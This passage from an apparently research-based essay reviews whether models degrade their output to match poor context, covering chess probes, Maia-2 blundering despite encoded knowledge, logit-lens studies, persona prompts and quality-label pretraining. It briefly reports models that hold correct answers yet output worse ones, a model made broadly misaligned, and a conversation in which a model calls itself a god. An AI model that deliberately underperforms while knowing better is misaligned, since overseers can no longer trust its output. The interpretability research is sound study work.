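The running-sum experiment is good evidence that something like quality matching survives post-training in models that answer directly. It is much weaker evidence for models that reason first, since they did just as well after a history full of errors. Frontier reasoning models still lost a few points in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, but this looks more like following a particular failed solution than adopting a lower standard. None of these experiments repeats the Codex design by giving a current reasoning model several of its own buggy programs before an unrelated problem.

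The experiment in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to how programmers use such models. In it, 15 coding agents extended their own programs as the requirements changed. Each new session started with the existing code but not the earlier conversation. In 77% of runs, complexity became more concentrated in large, tangled functions, and in 75.5% the share of redundant code grew. Human projects deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts.

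This could be quality matching, but programs also become harder to keep tidy as they grow, and the researchers didn't give any agent a cleaned-up version of its program to continue from. Instructions to write better code made the first versions cleaner, but quality then declined at the same rate. If the agents were mainly matching their own earlier code, a cleaner start should have slowed the decline.

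It is also unclear whether a model's own mistakes affect it more than other people's. They should, if bad work in the assistant's turns changes what the model infers about the Assistant character. Nam and colleagues' results are mixed. In coding, a single wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by 45%, while five wrong answers in the assistant's turns lowered it by 36%. On controversial questions, however, models switched sides in 28% of responses when their own earlier turns contained the opposite view, and in 18% when the user expressed it.

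## What the model still knows when it performs badly

Codex could write better code than it did after buggy examples, since it did so when given a better prompt. But this doesn't show whether, after the buggy examples, the network computed a correct solution and didn't output it, or never computed one at all.

If the model encodes knowledge in its activations without using it, someone with access to the network could recover the better work without changing the prompt. If the activations don't contain the knowledge, the context has to change.

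Chess suits this question because researchers can measure a player's skill and the quality of each move separately. A player's rating is calculated from game results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. Engines such as Stockfish, which play far better than any human, estimate how much each move helps or hurts. Many facts about a position, such as whether a player can capture the queen, follow directly from the rules. In programming, by contrast, no rating measures how careful someone is, and nobody has a complete list of the facts needed to write a given function.

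The experiments use probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some fact from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers called a direction, and seeing how the output changes.

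### A language model that estimates the players' skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Their only input was the text of each game, such as `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`, and they learned to predict the next character without being given the rules or the players' ratings. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

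Karvonen then trained probes to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The best probe on the larger model was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network with random weights. The untrained figure is that high because a probe can learn something about skill from almost any record of a game, so only the difference of 21 points is evidence that training taught the model to estimate skill. Estimating skill helps the model predict moves because weak players make different ones, just as spotting a careless programmer helps a code model predict code.

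To build a skill direction, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The model then played Stockfish at its lowest level, which has a rating of roughly 1300. The table gives the larger model's win rate over 5,000 games in each condition, with a draw counting as half a win:

| | Unchanged | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
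|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The games that begin with random moves resemble the Codex experiment, because the model has to continue from a poor start. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Karvonen argues that the model predicts weak moves because the random ones look like those of weak players, and that the skill direction counteracts this. The direction is the same in every position, so it can't contain the right move for any of them, and the better moves must come from ability the model already had.

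When games started normally, there was less lost performance to recover. Karvonen points out that the average player in the training data was rated 1690, already above the model's own level.

The explanation is plausible, but the probe's 99.4% result is weaker support for it than it appears. The probe could only answer "high" or "low", and its training games didn't start with random moves. Random moves also lead to positions that human players rarely reach, so the skill direction may have partly compensated for the model's unfamiliarity with them. The last column is even weaker evidence, because many kinds of damage to a network would make it play worse. Karvonen did check, however, that the model still made legal moves over 98% of the time.

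Steering also changes the computation being studied. If a steered model plays a good move, the model may have encoded that move before steering, or the skill direction may have caused a calculation the model wouldn't otherwise have made.

### The same position at different ratings

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model encodes before anyone intervenes. The model is Maia-2, a network trained on 169 million Lichess games to predict the move a human chess player of a given rating would make (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024, *Maia-2*).

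Maia-2 is a chess model, not a language model. It receives the current position and both players' ratings, but no earlier moves, so it doesn't have to infer how good the players are. One part of the network extracts features from the board. Two transformer blocks then combine those features in a way that depends on the ratings, and an output layer turns the result into a score for each move.

Jiao and colleagues kept Maia-2's weights and the position fixed and changed only the rating, in 11 steps from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They used 1.15 million positions in which the model's first choice was a blunder at the lowest rating, then switched to the best move at some higher rating and stayed there. They counted a move as a blunder if its estimated chance of winning was more than 10 percentage points below the best move's.

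They also wrote exact rules for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece has more attackers than defenders or whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once. In 93.6% of the positions, the model's move at high ratings dealt with at least one of these concepts that its move at low ratings did not.

The probes detected the concepts with an average accuracy of 96.0% after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy hardly changed with the rating, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points for the average concept. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network encoded the concepts in much the same way at both ratings. A threat to the queen was about as easy to detect from the activations whether or not Maia-2 responded to it.

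The researchers then tried two ways to recover better moves at low ratings. In the first, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features. They amplified the features most closely associated with a concept while Maia-2 chose its move, and amplified random features as a control.

For the second, they froze the rest of Maia-2 and retrained only the output layer, which has 8.2% of the parameters, to choose the best move. They trained a separate layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. The activations entering each new layer were the same as before, so any improvement had to come from how the new layer used them.

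The table shows how often the model chose the best move in positions it hadn't seen in training:

| Rating | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept's features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
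| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining cut the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0% at the ratings where Maia-2 had originally missed the best move. Jiao and colleagues conclude that a low rating mainly changes how the model uses its knowledge of these concepts and doesn't remove that knowledge.

### Does the chess result show unused knowledge?

The starting figure of 14.4% is low partly because the researchers chose only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at the lowest rating and right at the highest. In tests by Tang and colleagues, only about 22% of positions showed a switch from a worse move to the best one as the rating rose. The table therefore doesn't measure how well Maia-2 ordinarily plays at a low rating. Maia-2 may lack the knowledge needed for positions that it gets wrong at every rating.

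This selection also makes improvement easier, because a model that is always wrong can't get worse. The random features are a check on this effect, and they added only 1.9 points in the lowest band. Using positions that the model is known to be able to solve makes sense for the narrower question of whether it can play badly while still having the relevant knowledge.

A more serious worry is that the layer was retrained on low-rating activations paired with the correct moves. It can't calculate much by itself, since it scores each move with a weighted sum of the activations, but it could have learned to use faint traces in them that would otherwise be useless.

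To test this, Jiao and colleagues trained new output layers on activations from the highest rating only, where Maia-2 already chose the best move. These layers reached 80.0% in the lowest band, compared with 82.8% for the layers trained at every rating. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on training with low-rating activations.

That answers the worry about practice, but the layers still had some help. Each layer trained only on positions where a particular concept was present and the best move dealt with it, and the test positions were chosen the same way. On positions selected for other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the original layer in every band except the lowest.

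Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that each layer recovers specific knowledge instead of learning a generally stronger way to play. It also means the researchers had already chosen which concept mattered. Much of the difficulty of chess is deciding which of several threats to answer, and training a layer only to rescue attacked knights removes that decision. Feature steering gives the same kind of help, because the researchers choose which concept to amplify. A single output layer that improved low-rated play in all kinds of positions would be stronger evidence that Maia-2 had everything it needed to play better.

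A probe may also find a concept in a form the model can't use. Feature steering partly answers this objection, because it kept the original output layer and still improved the moves, while the probes' accuracy changed by less than one point. The amplified features must therefore be able to influence what Maia-2 plays. But in the lowest band, steering improved the moves only about two fifths as much as retraining did. Some of the remaining information may be readable only by a new output layer.

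Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that retraining the output layer doesn't locate the cause of the weak play either. The original output layer is the same for every rating, so the ratings affect the model's computation earlier, in the transformer blocks.

Maia-2's design may also make the stable probe results less surprising. The network processes the board before the ratings have any effect, and each transformer block adds to the features it receives without erasing them, so simple facts about the board could pass through nearly unchanged at any rating.

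Tang and colleagues' own probes suggest that more complex knowledge does change with the rating. The probes detected equally well at every rating whether a player had two bishops or could capture the queen, but they predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position less accurately at low ratings than at high ones. The 172 concepts are all facts about the current board, and none requires planning several moves ahead. A low rating may leave the network's knowledge of such facts intact and still reduce what it encodes about who is winning.

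The evidence therefore best supports the limited conclusion that Maia-2 can blunder even when its activations contain the facts needed to recognize the move as a mistake. The activations often also contain enough information to find the best move, once someone has identified the relevant concept.

### Better answers in the middle of a language model

Halawi and colleagues looked for unused knowledge in language models by reading answers from their intermediate layers. They fed the activations after each layer straight into the model's own output layer, a method called the logit lens. A correct answer read this way is stronger evidence of such knowledge than an accurate probe, because it means the answer is already in a form the output layer can use.

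In the early layers, the models were about equally accurate after true and false examples. In GPT-J, the two accuracies began to diverge around layers 13 and 14. Accuracy then tended to rise after true examples and fall after false ones.

The researchers also switched off all the layers after the 16th. After 40 false examples, this raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. After true examples, accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. With false examples, the model's answers were therefore better at layer 16 than at the end, although stopping there recovered only about 10 of the 28 percentage points lost with false examples.

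GPT-J was also the most striking case. The same kind of change raised GPT2-XL from 42.0% to 44.6% and GPT-NeoX from 45.2% to 46.1%. All 11 models improved, but the gains for these two are small compared with the margins of error.

The later layers may not have been making a mistake, because the false labels followed a consistent rule, such as swapping "positive" and "negative" on every review. A model that applies this rule to a new review is continuing the pattern correctly, and it has to identify the review's real tone to reverse it. However, earlier layers also did better than the full model when the example labels were random and there was no rule to follow.

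Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found a sharper version of the effect in six base models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one test, all eight examples were labeled "cat" and the next description was of a dog. No model got more than 12% of such items right. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed the right answer almost 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, but 0% of the time by layer 14. Replacing activations in five layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels restored 89% of the probability that the right answer had lost.

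Liu argues that computing the correct answer and then discarding it is inconsistent with Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, because no Bayesian reasoner would do this. That seems too strong, because a Bayesian account describes the final prediction, and a network may well need to recognise a dog before it works out what label the document would give the dog.

The figure of almost 100% also overstates what the model could normally do. When the labels were balanced instead of all pointing the wrong way, the right answer was just as readable in the middle layers, but the model's final accuracy was only 49%, so about half of the readable answers were still lost.

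Two other recent studies fit the idea that competing answers coexist until the later layers select one. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) used prompts in which a minority of the examples were wrong. Probes detected both the correct and the incorrect rule, most prominently in early-to-middle layers. *When Context Misleads* (2026) traced part of the effect of misleading examples in Qwen3-4B Base to neurons concentrated in layers 33 to 35. The examples increased these neurons' activity, which directly favoured the misleading answer.

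These experiments mostly involve short answers, often single words that also appear in the prompt, but a program can run to hundreds of tokens, and each token changes what should come next. A model could encode the right first line and still have no complete solution in its activations. If it then writes a bad first line, the right second line may be different too.

### How far this carries over to text

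Evidence from role-play is closer to the idea of imitating an author, but it is mixed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. They tested claims that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

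Prompting the model to play a character changed what it said but had little effect on the probes' truth scores for false claims the character would believe. Those claims did score higher than comparable falsehoods the character would reject. Even after further training on 300 answers in character, their scores rose by only 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training that made the model broadly misaligned had a larger effect, raising the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

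In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for some questions. They gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which the model makes mystical claims about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterwards, the model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

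The model's activations changed along with its answers. A probe for factual answers still mostly worked on general questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic it rated false answers as more factual than true ones. This reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could measure factuality reliably. Unlike in the experiments with false labels, applying this probe to an earlier layer did not give better answers.

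The results may differ because the chakra conversation contained claims about the topic of the test questions, whereas the prompts in Sturgeon and colleagues' study mainly described a character. Buggy examples are more like a character description, because they contain no claims about the next problem. But Lampinen and colleagues show that a probe trained in one context can be badly wrong in another. They also found that steering in the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A probe or "skill direction" developed on good code would need a separate check on bad code before anyone relied on it.

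Researchers don't yet have probes for code as dependable as the ones for chess. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction that separates correct programs from incorrect ones in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In earlier work, the best such directions had picked the correct program out of four candidates 41% to 63% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The new study tried hundreds of set-ups, and none was consistently the best. Training on pairs of programs that differed only in the bug didn't help.

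Even before a model starts writing code, its hidden states may carry some information about whether the code will be correct. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained probes on the prompt alone to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass. It also found that prompt length predicts success better than chance, so a probe that seems to detect a coming failure could be detecting only a long prompt. A comparison of buggy and correct examples would need to keep their lengths equal.

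A probe may be able to read the right answer from a model's activations before the model can use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short programs and asked for their output, always a single digit. To test whether the model could use the digit once a probe could read it, they copied a layer's activations into a prompt without the program and ran the remaining layers. On average, this first produced the right digit 10.7 layers after the probe could first read it, a delay of more than a third of the network's depth, and in some cases it never did.

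Signs of poor quality can also affect a language model at an earlier stage than they affect Maia-2. Maia-2 processes the board before the rating has any effect. In the Codex experiment, the buggy examples came before the new problem, so they could influence how the network processed that problem from the first layers on. They might therefore prevent a useful computation from happening at all, while a low rating can't prevent any computation in the part of Maia-2 that processes the board.

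Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work like Maia-2. They say that testing this would require reliable ways to set a language model's skill level and independent measures of what it knows. Code offers a partial substitute because tests can grade the result. Researchers could retrain a model's output layer on problems that follow correct examples, then use that layer unchanged on new problems that follow buggy examples. If the model wrote code as good as it writes after correct examples, its activations must still have contained the missing skill. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the skill might be absent or just encoded differently after buggy code.

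## Prompts that ask for or suggest high quality

Most users can't retrain a model's output layer because they don't have access to its weights, but they can change the prompt. They can include good work in it, as Chen and colleagues did by putting correct solutions before a new problem. They can also say that the work is good, for example in a comment above the code, or name an expert as its author.

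For a predictive model, all of these are evidence about the document it is continuing. Each one helps only if it appears more often with good work than with bad. Good examples are stronger evidence than claims of quality or expertise, because an author must be able to write correct code to include it. Anyone can make such claims, so their value depends on what usually follows them in the training data.

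### A filename and a comment

In 2023, the open research collaboration BigCode released two code models, StarCoderBase and StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters each. StarCoderBase was trained on a trillion tokens, mostly code in more than 80 programming languages. StarCoder is StarCoderBase trained further on 35 billion tokens of Python. Neither model was trained on instructions, so both count as base models here.

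Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, put the filename `solutions/solution_1.py` and then the comment "Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise" before each HumanEval problem. StarCoder could use a filename because about a fifth of its training files began with one. CodeGen has no way to mark a filename, so it received only the comment.

| | Ordinary prompt | With the added lines |
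|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 33.6% | 40.8% |
| StarCoderBase | 30.4% | Almost no change |
| CodeGen-16B-Mono | 29.3% | 28.1% |

StarCoder's improvement amounts to about 12 more problems solved out of 164, and CodeGen's loss to about 2 fewer. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.1 with the new prompt and 0.2 with the ordinary one. They also tried a few openings on the same problems, and the score of the best one usually overstates slightly how good it is.

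They were trying to stop models from leaving functions effectively empty. Every model they evaluated sometimes did this, writing only `pass` or a comment such as "Insert code here". This is a reasonable prediction because a function header followed by a description and sample results looks like a programming exercise, and exercise sheets leave the answer blank for the student. A file called `solutions/solution_1.py` is more likely to contain the answer.

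Some of StarCoder's improvement therefore probably came from attempting more problems rather than writing more careful code. Li and colleagues don't say how much. The improvement is useful either way, since two lines of text brought out an ability the model already had. But an empty answer means the model mispredicted what kind of document it was continuing, which is a different problem from imitating a careless programmer. Comparing pass rates among only the non-empty answers would help separate the two.

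The results also suggest that the effect of such cues depends on the model. StarCoder and StarCoderBase have the same design and share most of their training, yet the same two lines helped StarCoder and had almost no effect on StarCoderBase. The extra Python training may have strengthened StarCoder's association between solution files and finished code, or StarCoder may have left more functions blank to begin with. It isn't clear which line helped, because the researchers report no test of the filename or the comment alone on StarCoder. CodeGen's result suggests that the comment alone may help little. A phrase that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again on others.

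The same team tried a much longer prompt that turned StarCoder into a technical assistant. The prompt describes the assistant as "humble-but-knowledgeable" and then shows it solving programming problems in a series of conversations. The researchers call the result "somewhat capable yet brittle" and give sample conversations instead of scores.

In one of the example conversations that Li and colleagues print, a user asks why a factorial function doesn't work. The assistant replies that the running product should start at 1 and rewrites the function. But the new loop starts by multiplying by 0, so the function still returns 0 for every positive number. In the next exchange, the assistant uses it to write a function that counts combinations, which will usually fail because it divides by zero. StarCoder's prompt therefore describes the assistant as good at programming but also shows it making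 a mistake. Nobody measured whether this did any harm, but it illustrates that someone has to check whether the examples in a prompt are good.

### Telling an assistant that it is an expert

Users of assistants often begin prompts with lines like "You are an expert in math". In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested such personas on nine post-trained open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used 27 tasks with a total of 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics.

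Some personas stayed the same for a whole task. A Gemma model wrote the others to suit each question, at three levels of specialization. For one question, the persona might be an expert in math, in real analysis, or in the properties of the ceiling function (which rounds numbers up).

Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. Llama-3.1-70B benefited most. Personas with the middle level of specialization improved its performance on 37% of tasks and harmed it on none. The narrowest personas made Gemma-2-27B worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many. Across models, each step towards a narrower specialty added an average of 0.8 percentage points.

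Even this small gain may come from hints rather than the claim of expertise, since a persona written for one question can reveal how to answer it. For a question about the remainder of a sum, one of the sample personas is an expert in modular arithmetic, which is the method needed. Another task asks the model to answer from a passage that contradicts the facts. The sample persona for that task is an expert in applying such a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which also instructs the model to follow the passage.

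The researchers also gave the models irrelevant details, such as "Your name is Yumi" or "Your favorite color is green", using 12 names and 6 colors. Some lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Names or colors had a significant effect on between 14% and 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the effect was usually harmful.

Those percentages are somewhat inflated because they use the worst name or color for each task, and the worst of 12 would often look bad even if names made no real difference. But a separate analysis that didn't select the worst cases also found that irrelevant details significantly lowered accuracy on average. If a favorite color can change a score, a gain of a point or two from "expert" is weak evidence that the model responded to expertise.

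Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of their answers. This made the largest models more consistent, but it didn't help overall and made the smaller ones less accurate.

### Losses on facts, mixed results on writing

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested whether the effect depends on the type of task. They used 12 personas, including a mathematician, a software engineer and a professional writer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a description of each persona at three lengths, from about 5 to 150 tokens.

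They tested factual knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For open-ended work they used MT-Bench, which has ten questions in each of eight categories, and a separate language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table compares each model's normal score with its score when it had the persona for that subject or category:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
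|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.7% → 69.0% | 59.8% → 58.4% | 68.4% → 46.3% |
| Coding | 7.40 → 6.75 | 9.00 → 7.35 | 8.30 → 7.15 |
| Writing | 7.20 → 7.30 | 8.05 → 7.45 | 7.35 → 7.20 |
| Role-play | 7.55 → 7.65 | 8.60 → 7.05 | 6.67 → 7.75 |
| Extracting information | 6.15 → 6.35 | 8.98 → 6.25 | 5.55 → 7.20 |
| Science and engineering | 7.95 → 8.55 | 9.05 → 8.10 | 8.28 → 8.75 |

All three models lost accuracy on MMLU when given a persona. The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, so rambling or bad formatting can't explain the loss. In one comparison, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest personas (such as "You are a mathematician.") and 66.3% with the longest.

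Most of Llama's large drop comes from the social sciences, where accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing. The persona there was a general description of a helpful assistant, not a social scientist, and the same description lowered accuracy by only 6 points in another group of subjects. Something seems to have disrupted how Llama chose between answer letters, so the drop should not be read as a loss of knowledge.

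Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens behavior learned in post-training, such as tone and format, but interferes with recalling facts learned in pretraining. The MMLU losses fit this, as do some of the gains in the table. But the evidence that a persona improves writing is weak. Qwen's writing score rose by 0.1 points out of 10, and the other two models' scores fell slightly.

The coding result is more relevant to quality matching. The persona describes a senior engineer whose code is "correct first, clean second, and fast third" and passes every test on the first run. All three models scored lower on coding with this description than without it.

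This doesn't prove that their programs had more bugs, because the judge read the code and didn't run it. The persona also prefers "concise, correct implementations rather than verbose ones", while the judge scored depth and helpfulness as well as accuracy, so a model that followed the description might have lost marks for explaining less. The margins of error are also wide, with ten questions per category.

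The choice of expert hardly mattered overall. Across the eight MT-Bench categories, the matching experts averaged 7.53, 7.16 and 7.46 on the three models, while all 12 personas, including a critic and a safety monitor, averaged 7.61, 7.36 and 7.42. In two other models, trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the software engineer persona improved coding, but an average persona improved it nearly as much. Hu and colleagues attribute that improvement to the longer prompt rather than the expertise.

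The safety monitor persona had a clearer effect on its own task, raising the share of harmful requests that a model refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Unlike "expert", which mainly describes how good the model should be, this persona describes what it should do.

### Experience, urgency and format in code prompts

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* tested the effect of personas by running the code that models wrote. It gave five OpenAI models the problems in HumanEval+ with every combination of three persona settings, three levels of urgency and three output formats, making 27 prompts per problem. The prompts used no persona, a generic developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience. The moderate level of urgency asked for thorough and accurate work, and the extreme level described an emergency in which someone could lose their job.

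The next table gives average pass@1 for the four models that don't reason before answering. Each figure averages over nine prompts:

| | No persona | Developer | Senior developer | No urgency | Request for care | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.5% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 83.1% | 83.9% | 80.8% | 86.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.9% | 88.1% | 88.3% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
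| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Giving the persona fifteen years of experience made almost no difference. Asking GPT-4o for careful work raised its score by 5.4 points, more than any persona did for any model. The same request had no effect on the GPT-4.1 models, which already scored close to 90% and so had less room to improve.

The study's main finding is that the two GPT-4o models often scored 3 to 12 points lower than the separate effects would predict when a prompt combined a format, a persona and some urgency. GPT-4o-mini had the largest shortfall, when the prompt asked for careful work from a senior developer in JSON, a structured data format. Adding up the separate effects predicted 85.4%, but the model scored 73.2%.

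GPT-4o-mini scored 73.8% with none of these additions and 73.2% with the combination, a difference of one problem. The combination therefore did little harm, but it mostly failed to produce the gains that the format and the request for care had each brought separately. If the plain prompt scored unusually low by chance, each separate gain would look too large, and adding the gains together would count that error more than once. The expert persona doesn't seem to explain the missing gains either, since the score was also 73.2% with the generic developer.

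The fifth model, o3-mini, reasons before it answers. It solved 59.8% of problems with the plain prompt and at least 77% with any of the others. The researchers think structured formats help because of the model's hidden reasoning. It seems at least as likely that the plain prompt, which contained little besides the unfinished function, didn't make clear what o3-mini should return. As with StarCoder's blank functions, extra words can raise a score just by getting the model to return a usable answer.

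### Why base models may have more to gain

These persona studies all used post-trained models, which are tuned to give good answers by default. In the formula for inferring the author, post-training has already moved most of the weight to competent authors, so a persona that claims competence can't add much.

Claims of *incompetence* can still lower performance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also told their models that they had one of six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate school. Each step up raised performance by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 3.5 from the lowest level to the highest. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with the stated level of education in most tasks.

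A base model has no such default. StarCoder's gain of 7.2 points is weak evidence that wording can help more in that case, although some of the gain probably came from filling in blank functions. The closest test of a named expert is Lin and colleagues' "Professor Smith" prompt. It made a model's answers more truthful, but it also described a wish to be truthful. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers, 15 of which used only OpenAI models, and this was the clearest test on base models among them. They criticize it for lacking a proper comparison without a persona.

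The closest test of good examples is the Codex experiment. This evidence isn't enough to rank the three methods, because the models, tasks and comparisons were all different, and the models are old. A fair comparison would give one recent base model the same problems, preceded by correct examples, a comment praising the code, a line naming an expert author, or neutral text of the same length.

The larger gap in the evidence is that the StarCoder and assistant experiments used ordinary prompts without bad code, so they show only how much wording can improve results from a neutral prompt. Offsetting bad code is harder if each visible bug is strong evidence of a careless author. The Codex experiment did test prompts that contained bugs, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

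### Praise that is hard to believe

Cleo Nardo argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) that a big claim of expertise in a base model's prompt can backfire, even if a modest one helps a little. Praising a character makes a predictive model more accurate only if characters who receive that kind of praise on the internet tend to give correct answers.

Nardo compares two characters. Alice is smart and honest and has access to an online encyclopedia. Jane has an IQ of 9000, perfect honesty and a computer with unlimited power. Nobody writes this about a real person, so Jane is probably fictional. In bad fiction, authors call a character a genius and then have her make foolish mistakes because the plot needs them. The model might therefore have Jane talk about brilliant inventions but get the details wrong, and make more mistakes than Alice.

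In the worked example with careful and careless programmers, the predicted bug rate is 14% before the model has seen any code. If a filename such as `solution_1.py` is three times as common among careful authors, seeing it lowers the predicted rate to 8.5%. Suppose instead that 1 in 100,000 careful authors introduces a file as the work of the world's greatest programmer, but 1 in 10,000 careless authors does. The boast then multiplies the odds that the author is careless by ten, just as a buggy function does, and raises the predicted rate to 37%.

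Both phrases are rare, and both describe good code if taken literally. Their effect depends on how often good code, rather than bad code, follows them in the training data, and real experts may seldom say that they are experts. Even an honest label can be ambiguous, since a comment saying that the correct implementation follows could come from a textbook or from a forum post whose author is mistaken.

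Adding a guarantee doesn't solve the problem. Nardo imagines putting a sentence before Jane's description saying the story is "super-duper definitely 100% true and factual". If the model treated the guarantee as true, it would treat the description as true too. But the guarantee isn't especially credible, because it is part of the same document and writers of reliable documents don't usually talk like that. Nardo uses the philosopher Jacques Derrida's phrase "there is no outside-text" to mean that no part of a prompt has a special status that determines how the model interprets the rest.

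Nardo argues for this but reports no experiment. The persona studies come close to testing it, but not quite. Hu and colleagues' longest descriptions made the grandest claims, including decades of experience and several advanced degrees, and lowered MMLU scores the most. But they were also about 30 times as long as the shortest ones, so their length may explain the drop. The senior developer persona in the HumanEval+ study did no better than the generic one, but its claim of 15 years of experience is believable.

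Post-trained models are also unsuitable for testing this, because they have learned to treat a description at the start of a conversation as an instruction, so an absurd one might do little harm. A direct test would use a base model and change only the claimed level of skill, from a competent programmer to an impossible genius, while keeping the prompt the same length. If Nardo is right, the score should rise at first and then fall as the praise becomes less believable.

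One possible way around the problem is to use a marker that never appears in ordinary text. The model won't have learned to discount the marker from seeing it in fiction or boasts, but the marker will also mean nothing to the model until training pairs it with text of known quality.

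## Training models with explicit quality labels

Developers give a new marker a meaning by grading each training document, putting the grade in front of it, and training the model to predict the document given the grade. When someone uses the model, the software puts the best grade in front of the prompt.

Chen and colleagues suggested training with quality labels in 2021 as a possible remedy for the problem they had found in Codex. They cited CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues released in 2019. Its training documents began with "control codes", such as the source of the text, and users could steer the model by choosing a code (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, 2025). The chess network Maia-2 also has a kind of quality label, because it takes the players' ratings as an input.

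### Labeling poor text or deleting it

A model trained with quality labels learns *p*(text | *q*), where *q* is the label, instead of *p*(text). Setting *q* to "high" prompts the model for text like the highly graded part of the corpus. The model still learns from the poor text. For example, it can learn a library function's name from a buggy program while using the label to associate the bugs with a low grade.

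Filtering out low-quality text has the same goal as labeling it. With unlimited data and perfect learning, the two methods would be equivalent, because *p*(text | high) is exactly the distribution of the documents a filter would keep. Labels can do better only because real data are limited, so a model trained on filtered data sees less text or the same text repeatedly. However, a model trained with labels uses some of its capacity to learn to imitate low-quality text.

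In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in small models with 124 million parameters. They had three goals: avoiding offensive text, not revealing personal details, and following PEP 8, the Python style guide. Automatic graders scored each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. For the filtered models, they discarded the worst documents and repeated the rest until the amount of training was the same.

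Labels cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, where 1 means certainly toxic. For code, however, the filtered model followed the style guide more closely than the labeled one and did better on HumanEval. Of the models trained with grades, it was also the only one to match the ordinarily trained model when given a hundred attempts per problem.

The HumanEval result shows that a label can improve what the grader measures without improving what the user cares about. It provides little evidence about labels for correctness, because the grader checked things like spacing and line length, and a line can follow PEP 8 perfectly and still have an off-by-one error.

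### Tags based on test results

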